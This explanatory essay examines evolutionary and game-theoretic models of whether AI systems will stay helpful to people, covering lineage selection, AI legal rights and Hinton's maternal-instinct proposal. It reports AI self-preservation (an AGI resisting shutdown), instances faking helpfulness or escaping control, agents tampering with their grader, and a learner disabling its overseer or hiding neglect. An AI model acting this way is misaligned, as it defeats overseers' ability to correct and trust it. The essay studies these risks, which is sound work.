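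A shared preference for predictable prose is closer to a green beard than to kinship, and people can acquire this trait by asking a model to rewrite their text. The preference can still harm people who write for themselves, such as a small seller whose products an AI shopping assistant passes over. But a model gives up nothing when it picks a description, so these studies don't test whether it would make a sacrifice for a copy of itself. The models Laurito and colleagues tested included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old.

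### Helping humans as insurance

People can influence which AI systems spread by supporting the ones that help them, even without being related to them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026, preprint) models this possibility in four steps.

1. A lineage consists of AI instances that share the same weights and infrastructure. In each cycle of training and deployment, an "aligned" instance spends a fraction c of its resources on a service to people. A "self-directed" instance spends everything on making more instances.
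2. In most cycles nothing goes wrong. But with probability p, a failure hits the whole lineage at once, and its instances need to be restored before they can reproduce.
3. People may reward instances in normal cycles and restore them after failures. They support an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s.
4. The lineage with the highest long-run growth takes over.

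The difference between the two probabilities of support is the targeting coefficient, t = 2s − 1. It is 1 if people always support the right instances and 0 if they support both kinds equally. If B is the reward, as a fraction of an instance's resources, an aligned instance expects tB more in rewards than a self-directed one and gives up c. Selection therefore favours full alignment when

tB ≥ c

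This is Hamilton's rule with t in place of relatedness. If the reward is three times the cost, t must be at least 1/3, so people need to judge correctly only two-thirds of the time.

Selection doesn't favour helping people just because AI systems depend on them. Suppose one lineage uses some of its resources to make humanity richer, and a richer humanity builds more data centres for every lineage. The helpful lineage falls behind because its competitors get the same benefit without using their own resources. When t = 0, selection never favours alignment, however much AI systems need people.

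Suppose people give no rewards and only restore instances after failures. Helping then works like insurance, because it slows growth in normal cycles but allows part of the lineage to survive a failure. Take a failure probability of 2% per cycle and c = 0.1, with perfect targeting and instances that cannot repair themselves. If a share f of instances help, each normal cycle multiplies the lineage's size by 1 − 0.1f relative to a lineage that never helps, and only the share f survives a failure. The table shows five lineages over 49 normal cycles and one failure.

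| Instances that help | Size before the failure | Share restored | Size after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0% | 0 |
| 5% | 78 | 5% | 3.9 |
| 20% | 37 | 20% | 7.4 |
| 50% | 8.1 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 100% | 0.6 | 100% | 0.6 |

The lineage in which 20% of instances help ends up largest. To find the best share exactly, we can maximise the average logarithm of growth, since growth multiplies from one cycle to the next:

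0.02 log f + 0.98 log(1 − 0.1f)

The maximum is at f = 0.2, or p/c. Mistakes and self-repair reduce this share. If h is a lineage's capacity to restore itself, as a fraction of people's capacity to restore it, then

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/t − (1 − p)h/t

and f is zero whenever the formula gives a negative number. The second term is the restoration that self-directed instances receive by mistake. The third is restoration that the lineage doesn't need people for. With p = 0.02 and c = 0.1, selection favours these shares of helpful instances.

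| Accuracy (s) | No self-repair | Self-repair at 10% of human capacity | Self-repair at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 0.95 | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Alignment requires an accuracy of at least about 0.855, even if the lineage can't repair itself at all. Once self-repair exceeds about 20% of human capacity, even perfect accuracy doesn't produce alignment.

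Even if some AI instances remain aligned, their share may be too small for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned instances help the human population grow and self-directed ones harm it, and that both effects increase as AI becomes more abundant. If these effects eventually outweigh all other influences on the population, an aligned share of 20% is enough only if each aligned instance does at least four times as much good as each self-directed one does harm. With a share of 4%, it must do at least 24 times as much.

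### How the support can erode

The first danger is that a lineage can become autonomous by investing in its own repair systems instead of helping people. With 95% accuracy, and human capacity set to 1, a unit of resources spent on people yields the lineage 0.9/0.1 = 9 units of restoration. If a unit spent on self-repair yields more than 9, selection favours lineages that stop helping people altogether and invest in self-repair instead.

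Growth can have the same effect without any new technology. If people can restore only a fixed number of instances, each instance gets less human help as the AI population grows, while its capacity for self-repair stays the same. Suppose targeting is perfect and self-repair equals 10% of human capacity per instance, so 10% of instances help. When the AI population doubles, self-repair equals 20% of human capacity per instance, and the helpful share falls to 0.4%. This applies when restoration depends on scarce resources such as engineers' time or replacement hardware, but not when a software patch can restore any number of copies.

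The third danger is that people will leave it to others to check which systems are helpful, since everyone benefits when the helpful ones spread. Suppose those who check are right 95% of the time, while the rest support systems at random. Average accuracy falls below 85.5% once more than about 21% of people stop checking, and alignment then disappears. If those who check get some extra benefit, checking can sustain itself, but only if enough people already do it.

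Lo and Zhao model this as natural selection among humans, in which people who don't check have more children. That would take generations, but people can stop checking as soon as they notice that others are doing it for them, so the problem could arise much faster. On the other hand, a tax-funded public agency could do the checking for everyone.

When there are fewer people to restore AI systems, the reason to help people weakens, which can reduce their numbers further. In one set of 1,000 simulations with identical starting conditions, humans survived in only 52%. The outcome depended on when failures happened, because early failures held back the AI population while the human population grew. In this model, AI systems that can't repair themselves at all can't drive humanity to extinction. As people become scarcer, each failure destroys more of the AI population, which reduces the harm AI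 systems do to people.

Direct control could replace rewards for a time. Suppose people block some of the replication of any instance they judge to be self-directed, and 10% of their judgements are wrong. Helping uses 10% of an instance's resources, faking helpfulness uses 15%, and escaping control uses 20%. Helping is the best strategy only if the penalty blocks between about 12% and 56% of replication. A weaker penalty doesn't deter self-directed instances, and a stronger one blocks so much replication of misjudged helpful instances that faking becomes the better strategy. Lo and Zhao point to an evaluation at OpenAI in 2026, in which many of roughly 1,200 agents worked on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. This shows that AI agents can target their evaluators, but not that selection produced the behaviour.

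### Testing the model's assumptions

Small changes to Lo and Zhao's model can have large effects. It assumes that each instance decides independently whether to help, so a lineage can insure itself by having 20% of its instances help. But copies of an AI model share the same weights and may all act alike. In the extreme case where they always do, selection favours either full alignment or none. With p = 0.02, c = 0.1 and no self-repair, full alignment then requires an accuracy above 99.4%. Even with perfect accuracy, self-repair at 0.6% of human capacity is enough to eliminate full alignment.

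Rewards, by contrast, increase the helpful share. At 95% accuracy without self-repair, a reward worth 5% of an instance's resources raises it from 15% to 31%, and a reward of 10% raises it to 100%. The case with rewards is closer to the present, because customers pay for useful models every month, whereas a failure that wipes out every copy of a model must be very rare when developers keep backups. The calculation without rewards better fits a future in which AI systems no longer need customers but still need rescuing.

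In the model, people are also a single group that rewards whatever helps humanity. In reality, a company restores the AI systems that make money. The company may identify these very accurately, but a system can please its customers while harming everybody else, for example by writing convincing scams. So t can be high for service to customers but low for service to people in general.

Selection may also be too slow to matter. In simulations, populations took a median of 600 to 2,200 AI generations to approach the share that selection favours after people stopped controlling which systems replicated. At 50 AI generations per human generation, that is 12 to 45 human generations. Developers could retrain or replace their models many times before then. Hendrycks imagines AI systems that redesign themselves thousands of times an hour, which would make selection much faster. But such systems might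 also need much less from people.

Nobody has good estimates of the model's parameters. When Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations from ranges they considered illustrative, only 2.4% produced enough alignment for human survival. A reward of 20% raised this to 36%, and more favourable ranges for four of the parameters raised it to 99.7%. These percentages reflect the chosen ranges and are almost no evidence of humanity's chances. The model is more useful for identifying what to measure, especially how accurately people can recognise helpful systems and how well those systems could manage without people.

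### Could legal rights make the exchange last?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose a legal way to keep humans and AI systems trading. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The law currently treats AI systems as their developers' property. A company that finds its AGI has somewhat different goals will want to switch it off or retrain it. The AGI can expect this, so it has a reason to resist, which gives people a stronger reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other, although both would be better off if neither did.

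Threatening an AGI with punishment adds little deterrence if it already expects people to shut it down. Giving it a right not to be shut down arguably doesn't solve the problem either, because people could not credibly promise to respect that right as AI became more capable, and because the right makes AI systems better off only by making people correspondingly worse off.

They propose instead that AGIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. For example, an AGI might develop a cancer treatment in exchange for computing time. A contract between the two sides not to destroy each other would be worthless, since nobody would be left to enforce it. But courts can enforce many small contracts, and the prospect of future trade gives both sides a reason to remain peaceful.

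In the repeated donation game, cooperation depends on how likely the AGI thinks further exchanges are. With b = 3 and c = 1, an AGI that sees an 80% chance of being replaced before the next exchange has a δ of 0.2, which is too low for cooperation. If rights reduced that chance to 10%, δ would be 0.9 and continued trade would be worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 to each side, so an attack would have to gain the AGI more than 20 to be worthwhile. If trade with people brought the AGI only 0.1 per round, with the same δ, an attack would be worthwhile if it gained more than 1.

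Contracts would also solve part of the targeting problem. A buyer pays the system that did the work, and a buyer who checks the work benefits from checking. A seller won't willingly accept a price below its own cost, so the reward covers the cost without anyone having to calculate it. Contracts don't solve the problem for benefits that nobody can sell separately, such as a stable climate.

Whether people would have anything to sell is less clear. Salib and Goldstein argue that human labour could keep some value even if AGIs were better at everything, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AGI can produce 100 designs or 100 repairs in an hour, and a person can produce 1 design or 5 repairs. The AGI gives up one design for each repair it makes, so it would gain by giving the person fewer than 5 designs for an hour of repairs. The person could make only 1 design in that hour, so both would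 gain from any trade between 1 and 5 designs.

This shows that both sides can gain from trade, but the AGI might gain more by taking what the person has. If the land and electricity that support one person could run another AGI for an hour, taking them would be worth 100 designs, compared with at most 5 from trading. The person's wage might also be too low to live on. Comparative advantage therefore protects people only while property law holds, and an AGI powerful enough to ignore a court would not need to respect property law.

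Rights could also make AGIs independent of humans sooner. An AGI that earns money and owns property can buy its own data centres and pay for its own repairs, and in Lo and Zhao's model, self-repair removes the incentive to help. Hendrycks warns that governments might grant AI systems rights, such as a right not to be deactivated, and then find it hard to take back their power. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not prevent every conflict, and regard them as a precondition for imposing legal duties on AGIs. An AGI with property at least has something to lose from a fine. But a contract gives an AGI no reason to help someone who has nothing to sell, unlike the motherly care for people that Geoffrey Hinton proposes building into AI.

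## Is parental care a usable model for an AI that cares about people?

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, expects capable AI agents to try to stay in operation and gain more control, because both are useful for almost any other goal. He doubts that people can dominate machines more intelligent than themselves, so at a conference in August 2025 he proposed giving AI "maternal instincts". As Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*, he called a mother controlled by her baby "the only model we have" of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

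Hinton has repeated the proposal several times. According to the Canadian technology site BetaKit, he told a Toronto audience in 2026 that AI should care more about people than about itself, and called the idea "the best I can do here, so far". The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reported that he said at the Starmus festival in Tenerife in October 2026 that a baby's cry can determine what its mother does, although she is far more capable. He has not said how to build such a machine, and Entrepreneur reports that he doesn't know.

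### Would a machine keep its instinct?

A machine that can rewrite its own code could delete its concern for people. Hinton answered this objection at Starmus with the example of a mother, who may want to sleep when her baby cries but wouldn't want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer.

Whether parental care works as a model depends on why the machine helps. Suppose the machine can give up 1 unit of payoff to give a person 3, and it values the person's payoff half as much as its own (α = 1/2). Helping is then worth 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 to the machine. If it deleted its concern for the person, it would stop helping and, by its present values, lose 0.5 per encounter.

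Now suppose another machine helps only to avoid an unpleasant internal signal, equivalent to a loss of 1.5, which it receives whenever it ignores someone in need. It also helps, because it loses only 1 by helping. But if the signal were removed, it could ignore the person and lose nothing. The table shows what each machine expects per encounter, judged by its present preferences.

| | Keeps the instinct | Deletes it |
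|---|---|---|
| **Wants the person to do well** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Wants the signal to stop** | −1 | 0 |

Hinton argues that "most" AI mothers would keep their maternal instinct even if they could delete it. This requires a desire for people's welfare that isn't a means to anything else. Nobody can confirm such a desire just by watching a machine help, because a machine that helps for some other reason would also help everyone it meets until it learns to edit itself. The argument also covers only deliberate deletion, not accidental changes during further training. Even if most AI mothers kept the instinct, competition among AI systems could favour those that didn't.

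### How much does a baby control?

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist when Hinton made his proposal, had already given a different example of the less intelligent directing the more intelligent. In a post quoted by Futurism, he wrote that political, business and military leaders often have staff who are smarter than they are. This is a fair objection to Hinton's claim that a mother and her baby are the only example. But staff work for pay and can lose their jobs, whereas a mother looks after a baby that can't repay her. Parental care is therefore more relevant to a future in which people have nothing to offer AI.

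A baby's control is also narrow. Its cry brings its mother to the cot, but she decides whether to feed it or call a doctor, and the baby has no say in where the family lives. Most adults would want more influence over their lives than that.

LeCun described Hinton's idea as a simplified version of his own "objective-driven AI", according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. In LeCun's version, the system's architecture allows only actions that serve objectives people have set, within built-in guardrails. These include subservience to humans, empathy, and simple rules such as not running people over. He compares them to the drives that evolution built into animals. Subservience and empathy can conflict, though, as when a toddler demands a kitchen knife and his mother refuses to give it to him.

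LeCun's design for an autonomous machine also has a place for such drives, a module that computes an "intrinsic cost", which is a number the machine tries to keep low over the long run. A passage quoted in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* suggests motivating empathy by lowering this cost when the machine perceives joy in nearby humans. But people can look joyful without being well, so a machine with this drive might learn to make them smile without improving their well-being.

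### What evolution supplies

Kin selection favours a mother's care for her child because their relatedness is 1/2. A machine's relatedness to people is 0, so kin selection would not lead it to care for them.

*Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019) argues that AI never had to evolve, so it has no survival instinct and no resulting urge to dominate. Hinton's concern applies even without that instinct, because a machine can't finish its work after someone switches it off and so has a reason to resist. LeCun's argument also implies that AI has no inherited urge to care.

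The selection pressure behind parental care is therefore unavailable, but engineers might still copy the psychology that it produced.

### Care responds to cues

Animal parents respond to signs of relatedness, such as a smell, a cry or a chick's position in the nest. These signs can mislead them, as when birds feed cuckoo chicks.

Selection can favour a rule of feeding every chick in the nest even if parents often feed cuckoos by mistake. Suppose a fifth of the chicks in nests are cuckoos. A parent's average relatedness to a chick in its nest is then 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.4. With b = 3 and c = 1, feeding every chick changes the parent's inclusive fitness by 0.4 × 3 − 1 = 0.2 per chick. Selection favours the rule until a third of the chicks are cuckoos, and beyond that point if birds that try to be selective sometimes starve their own young.

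People's parental feelings also extend beyond their own children. They adopt babies, and LeCun notes that humans and many other animals protect and befriend helpless or cute members of other species, including some they might otherwise eat. A biologist would see this as care misfiring, but it is encouraging for Hinton's purpose because people would be in the position of the adopted baby, or of a kitten whose owner really does want it to be well.

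The way people treat animals in general is less encouraging. Many people who love dogs also eat pigs. Even a devoted owner decides what a pet eats, whether it breeds and when to have it put down. A machine that cared about us the way we care about cats might keep us safe and comfortable without letting us decide anything important.

Copying the cues that trigger parental care would also cause errors. A machine that responded to cries for help might neglect people who suffer quietly. Another program could imitate a person in distress and get resources meant for people, as a cuckoo chick gets food meant for its host's young. The machine could also learn to stop the cries without removing their cause.

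### When parents stop caring

Parents in many species desert their young when food is short or the brood is unlikely to survive, which can leave them more resources for later offspring. A machine has no later offspring to save for, so a designer could copy parental care without the desertion. But most machines will have other work to do, and if that work becomes valuable enough, a machine could abandon the people in its care to do it.

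Even parents who don't desert their young disagree with them about how much care to give. Robert Trivers explained this conflict in 1974. A mother is equally related to all her children, but a child is twice as closely related to itself as to a full sibling. Suppose another month of nursing delays the next baby and lowers its expected fitness by 1. Selection favours mothers who stop nursing once another month would add less than 1 to the present baby's expected fitness. It favours babies who demand milk until another month would add less than 1/2, or 1/4 if the next baby will be a half-sibling.

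A machine that looked after many people would face a similar conflict. Suppose a stranger would gain 1 from the machine's next hour. An impartial machine should leave you for the stranger once that hour is worth less than 1 to you. If you care half as much about the stranger as about yourself, you would want the machine to stay until the hour is worth less than 1/2 to you. Everyone would therefore have a reason to exaggerate their needs. The machine would have to check what people need, since helping whoever complained most would encourage more exaggeration.

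### Is there a maternal instinct?

Harrison Dupré, in *The "Godfather of AI" Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, objects that science doesn't support the idea that a maternal instinct switches on in women when they give birth. Many mothers don't bond with their babies immediately, and the bond often develops over time. She quotes the journalist Chelsea Conaboy, who argues that men constructed this picture of motherhood over decades and called it science. The article doesn't describe particular studies. It disputes that parents' love for their children is automatic and specific to women, but doesn't deny that the love exists.

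Hinton's proposal doesn't need that claim. Fathers and adoptive parents also care for children, and Harrison Dupré notes that Hinton mentioned social pressure as well as instinct. If parents come to care partly by looking after a baby, engineers should focus more on how they train a machine and less on finding one module to build in.

The philosopher Paul Thagard raises a different problem. According to TechCentral.ie, he argues that human maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. The article adds that machines can at best simulate caring, which guarantees nothing about their behaviour when incentives change. To someone who needs help, it matters more whether the help continues than whether the machine has hormones. Changing incentives are a more serious worry, and researchers can test whether a machine keeps helping when neglect is made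 more rewarding.

### A guardian that does too much

An AI that never stopped caring could still harm people by doing everything for them. Stuart Russell calls this danger "enfeeblement", in which people gradually lose the knowledge they need to maintain their own civilisation. Rousse (2026) argues in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* that people could lose something more basic, the capacity to care about anything. If AI drafts our letters, recommends our choices and arranges our dealings with one another, we get less practice at working out what matters to us and at keeping promises.

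Rousse's reply draws on the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the writer Brian Christian. A good caregiver helps the other person become able to act independently, and sometimes refuses what they ask for. By this standard, an AI tutor cares for a student by helping them work out an argument, whereas writing the essay on request would be catering to them. Hinton seems to want AI to care in this way. According to one of his slides in Toronto, AI should want people "to realize their full but rather limited potential".

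This reply makes dependence less likely but gives the machine more authority, since it has to decide when to overrule people for their own good. Parents have this authority over small children and give it up as the children grow, but in Hinton's picture the machine remains more intelligent than people, so it might never see a reason to do the same. Rousse offers useful questions for designers, such as whether a system supports or replaces a person's own effort to express a concern, but doesn't test whether systems designed this way leave people more capable.

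### How genes shape brains

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller has proposed that AI researchers study a more general problem that evolution has already solved. Genes change only over generations, yet they build fast, flexible brains whose behaviour usually helps spread those genes. Humans would face a similar problem with a superintelligent AI, because they would build it but could not direct each of its decisions.

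Genes influence behaviour partly by building circuits that determine what a brain finds rewarding. In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated creatures that inherited two neural networks. One rated situations as good or bad and stayed fixed for life. The other chose actions and learned to reach situations that the first rated as good. Creatures whose first network rated dangerous situations as good got better at harmful behaviour, such as running towards predators, and selection removed them.

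Miller points out that animals have many specific drives rather than a single drive to maximise offspring. An animal that chose the wrong mate would learn of its mistake too late, if at all, and others could easily manipulate a single reward signal. This suggests building an AI's care for people from several drives, such as protecting them from danger and sharing resources with them. He also warns that evolution reached its solutions through an enormous number of failures, which we tend to overlook because we see only the survivors.

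The number of failures is weak evidence of how hard the problem would be for an engineer, because evolution solves even easy problems by trial and error. Contraception is a better reason for caution, because it lets people satisfy a drive that evolved because it led to reproduction, without reproducing. A clever machine might likewise find ways to satisfy its caring drives without helping anyone.

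### A network that learned to bring water

When asked in November 2025 whether work on his proposal had begun, Hinton answered "Not really". Balogh (2026) quotes this reply in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, a preprint that tries to make the idea precise. Balogh argues that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother. In his experiments, a teacher network (the "mother") trains a learner network (the "child") to look after simulated people.

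The people sometimes get thirsty, and the learner has two steps to bring them water. The water may be poisoned, in which case the learner can use a step to replace it. The learner receives a reward of 3 for bringing clean water and a separate reward for working on its own task.

1. The designer fixes a score for each outcome: 1 if nobody comes to harm, 0.2 if a request goes unanswered and 0 if someone gets poisoned water.
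2. The learner trains a measure that gives each action the best score it can still guarantee afterwards. The learner's own reward doesn't affect this measure.
3. During training, the teacher stops harmful actions and carries out the right action itself. The learner gets no reward for the action it tried.
4. When the learner acts, it may choose only actions that score at least 1/2, or those with the highest score if none reaches 1/2. Among these, it chooses whichever brings it the most reward.

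For example, someone is thirsty, the water is poisoned and two steps remain.

| Action | Score for this step alone | Score including later steps | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the water | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Do its own task | 1 | 0.2 | No |
| Give the poisoned water | 0 | 0 | No |

Working for one step harms nobody at once, but it leaves too little time to replace the water and then serve it.

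Balogh calls the last rule a veto and shows why a fixed penalty for harm is weaker. With a penalty of 100, the learner neglects people once the reward for its own task exceeds 103. A fixed weight on people's payoffs has the same weakness, since an agent with α = 1/2 will give someone 3 only if it loses less than 1.5 by helping. Under the veto, no reward can justify avoidable neglect, which is one way to interpret Hinton's demand that AI care more about us than about itself.

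This priority is harmless in Balogh's world because nobody else depends on the learner's task. But a hospital's machine shouldn't abandon a patient to fetch a visitor some water. The designer would have to include the patient's needs, and how serious each one is, in the scores for harm.

### Does the care last?

In the main test, the learner trained in a world with two people. Balogh then removed the teacher, moved the learner to a world with four people and raised the reward for its own task from 2 to 60. In all five runs, harm stayed at the lowest level possible in that world. This result addresses the worry about changing incentives, but only for a very simple machine with a protected veto.

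A second test examined whether care survives further learning. Balogh trained networks on a new task while deliberately making their internal representations of harmless and harmful speech more alike. A protective rule allowed a change only if the network still made all its earlier judgements about care with a safe margin. The three protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 short episodes. Without the rule, the networks got as many as 18 of their 48 basic judgements wrong during training. The protected networks made the same choices as a program that calculated the right answer from an exact model of the world. Their advantage is that they could keep their judgements about care while learning a new task.

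Care that depends on cues can fail when the cues are wrong, as another experiment shows. Balogh gave learners a new action that hid neglect. One learner's measure relied on reports of what had happened, in which hiding neglect always counted as fine. That learner took the action on almost every step and caused 22 times the unavoidable level of harm, while reported harm was zero. A learner whose measure relied on the person's actual state classified the same action as neglect and avoided it whenever someone needed water. This solution requires the machine to observe people's condition accurately, which is much harder outside a simulation.

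An earlier test, which Balogh had preregistered, failed. Two of its criteria were badly chosen, and one of these set the limit on harm below the unavoidable level. But one of the test's five runs also caused avoidable harm, because the measure included only immediate consequences. Two of 15 further runs remained stuck in the same way. The main test used scores that included later steps, as in the table, and did not have this problem.

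The guarantees apply only to worlds the designer has described correctly and completely. When Balogh allowed two people to ask for water at once, the old judgements permitted unsafe actions. Working for one step is safe if one person is waiting for clean water, but not if two are, because the learner can serve only one person per step. The learner also received a ready-made description of who needed help, the state of the water and the time left. A language model would have to work these out from what people write.

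Balogh did not test Hinton's claim that a caring machine would choose to keep caring, because the guarantees assume that the learner can't alter the veto or the protective rule. In a separate experiment, the learner could switch off its teacher during training, after which nothing interrupted its rewards. When bringing water earned a reward of 3, switching the teacher off became worthwhile once the learner's own task earned more than about 3.7 per step. Balogh also did not test a learner more intelligent than its teacher, the situation that worries Hinton.

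Balogh has not tried the method on large language models, but he cites evidence that they can pass on dispositions. Cloud and colleagues found that a student model could acquire a teacher model's trait from number sequences that never mentioned it, at least when the two models shared a base model or behaved very similarly. A caring model might pass on its care this way, but Cloud and colleagues found that harmful dispositions can spread the same way.
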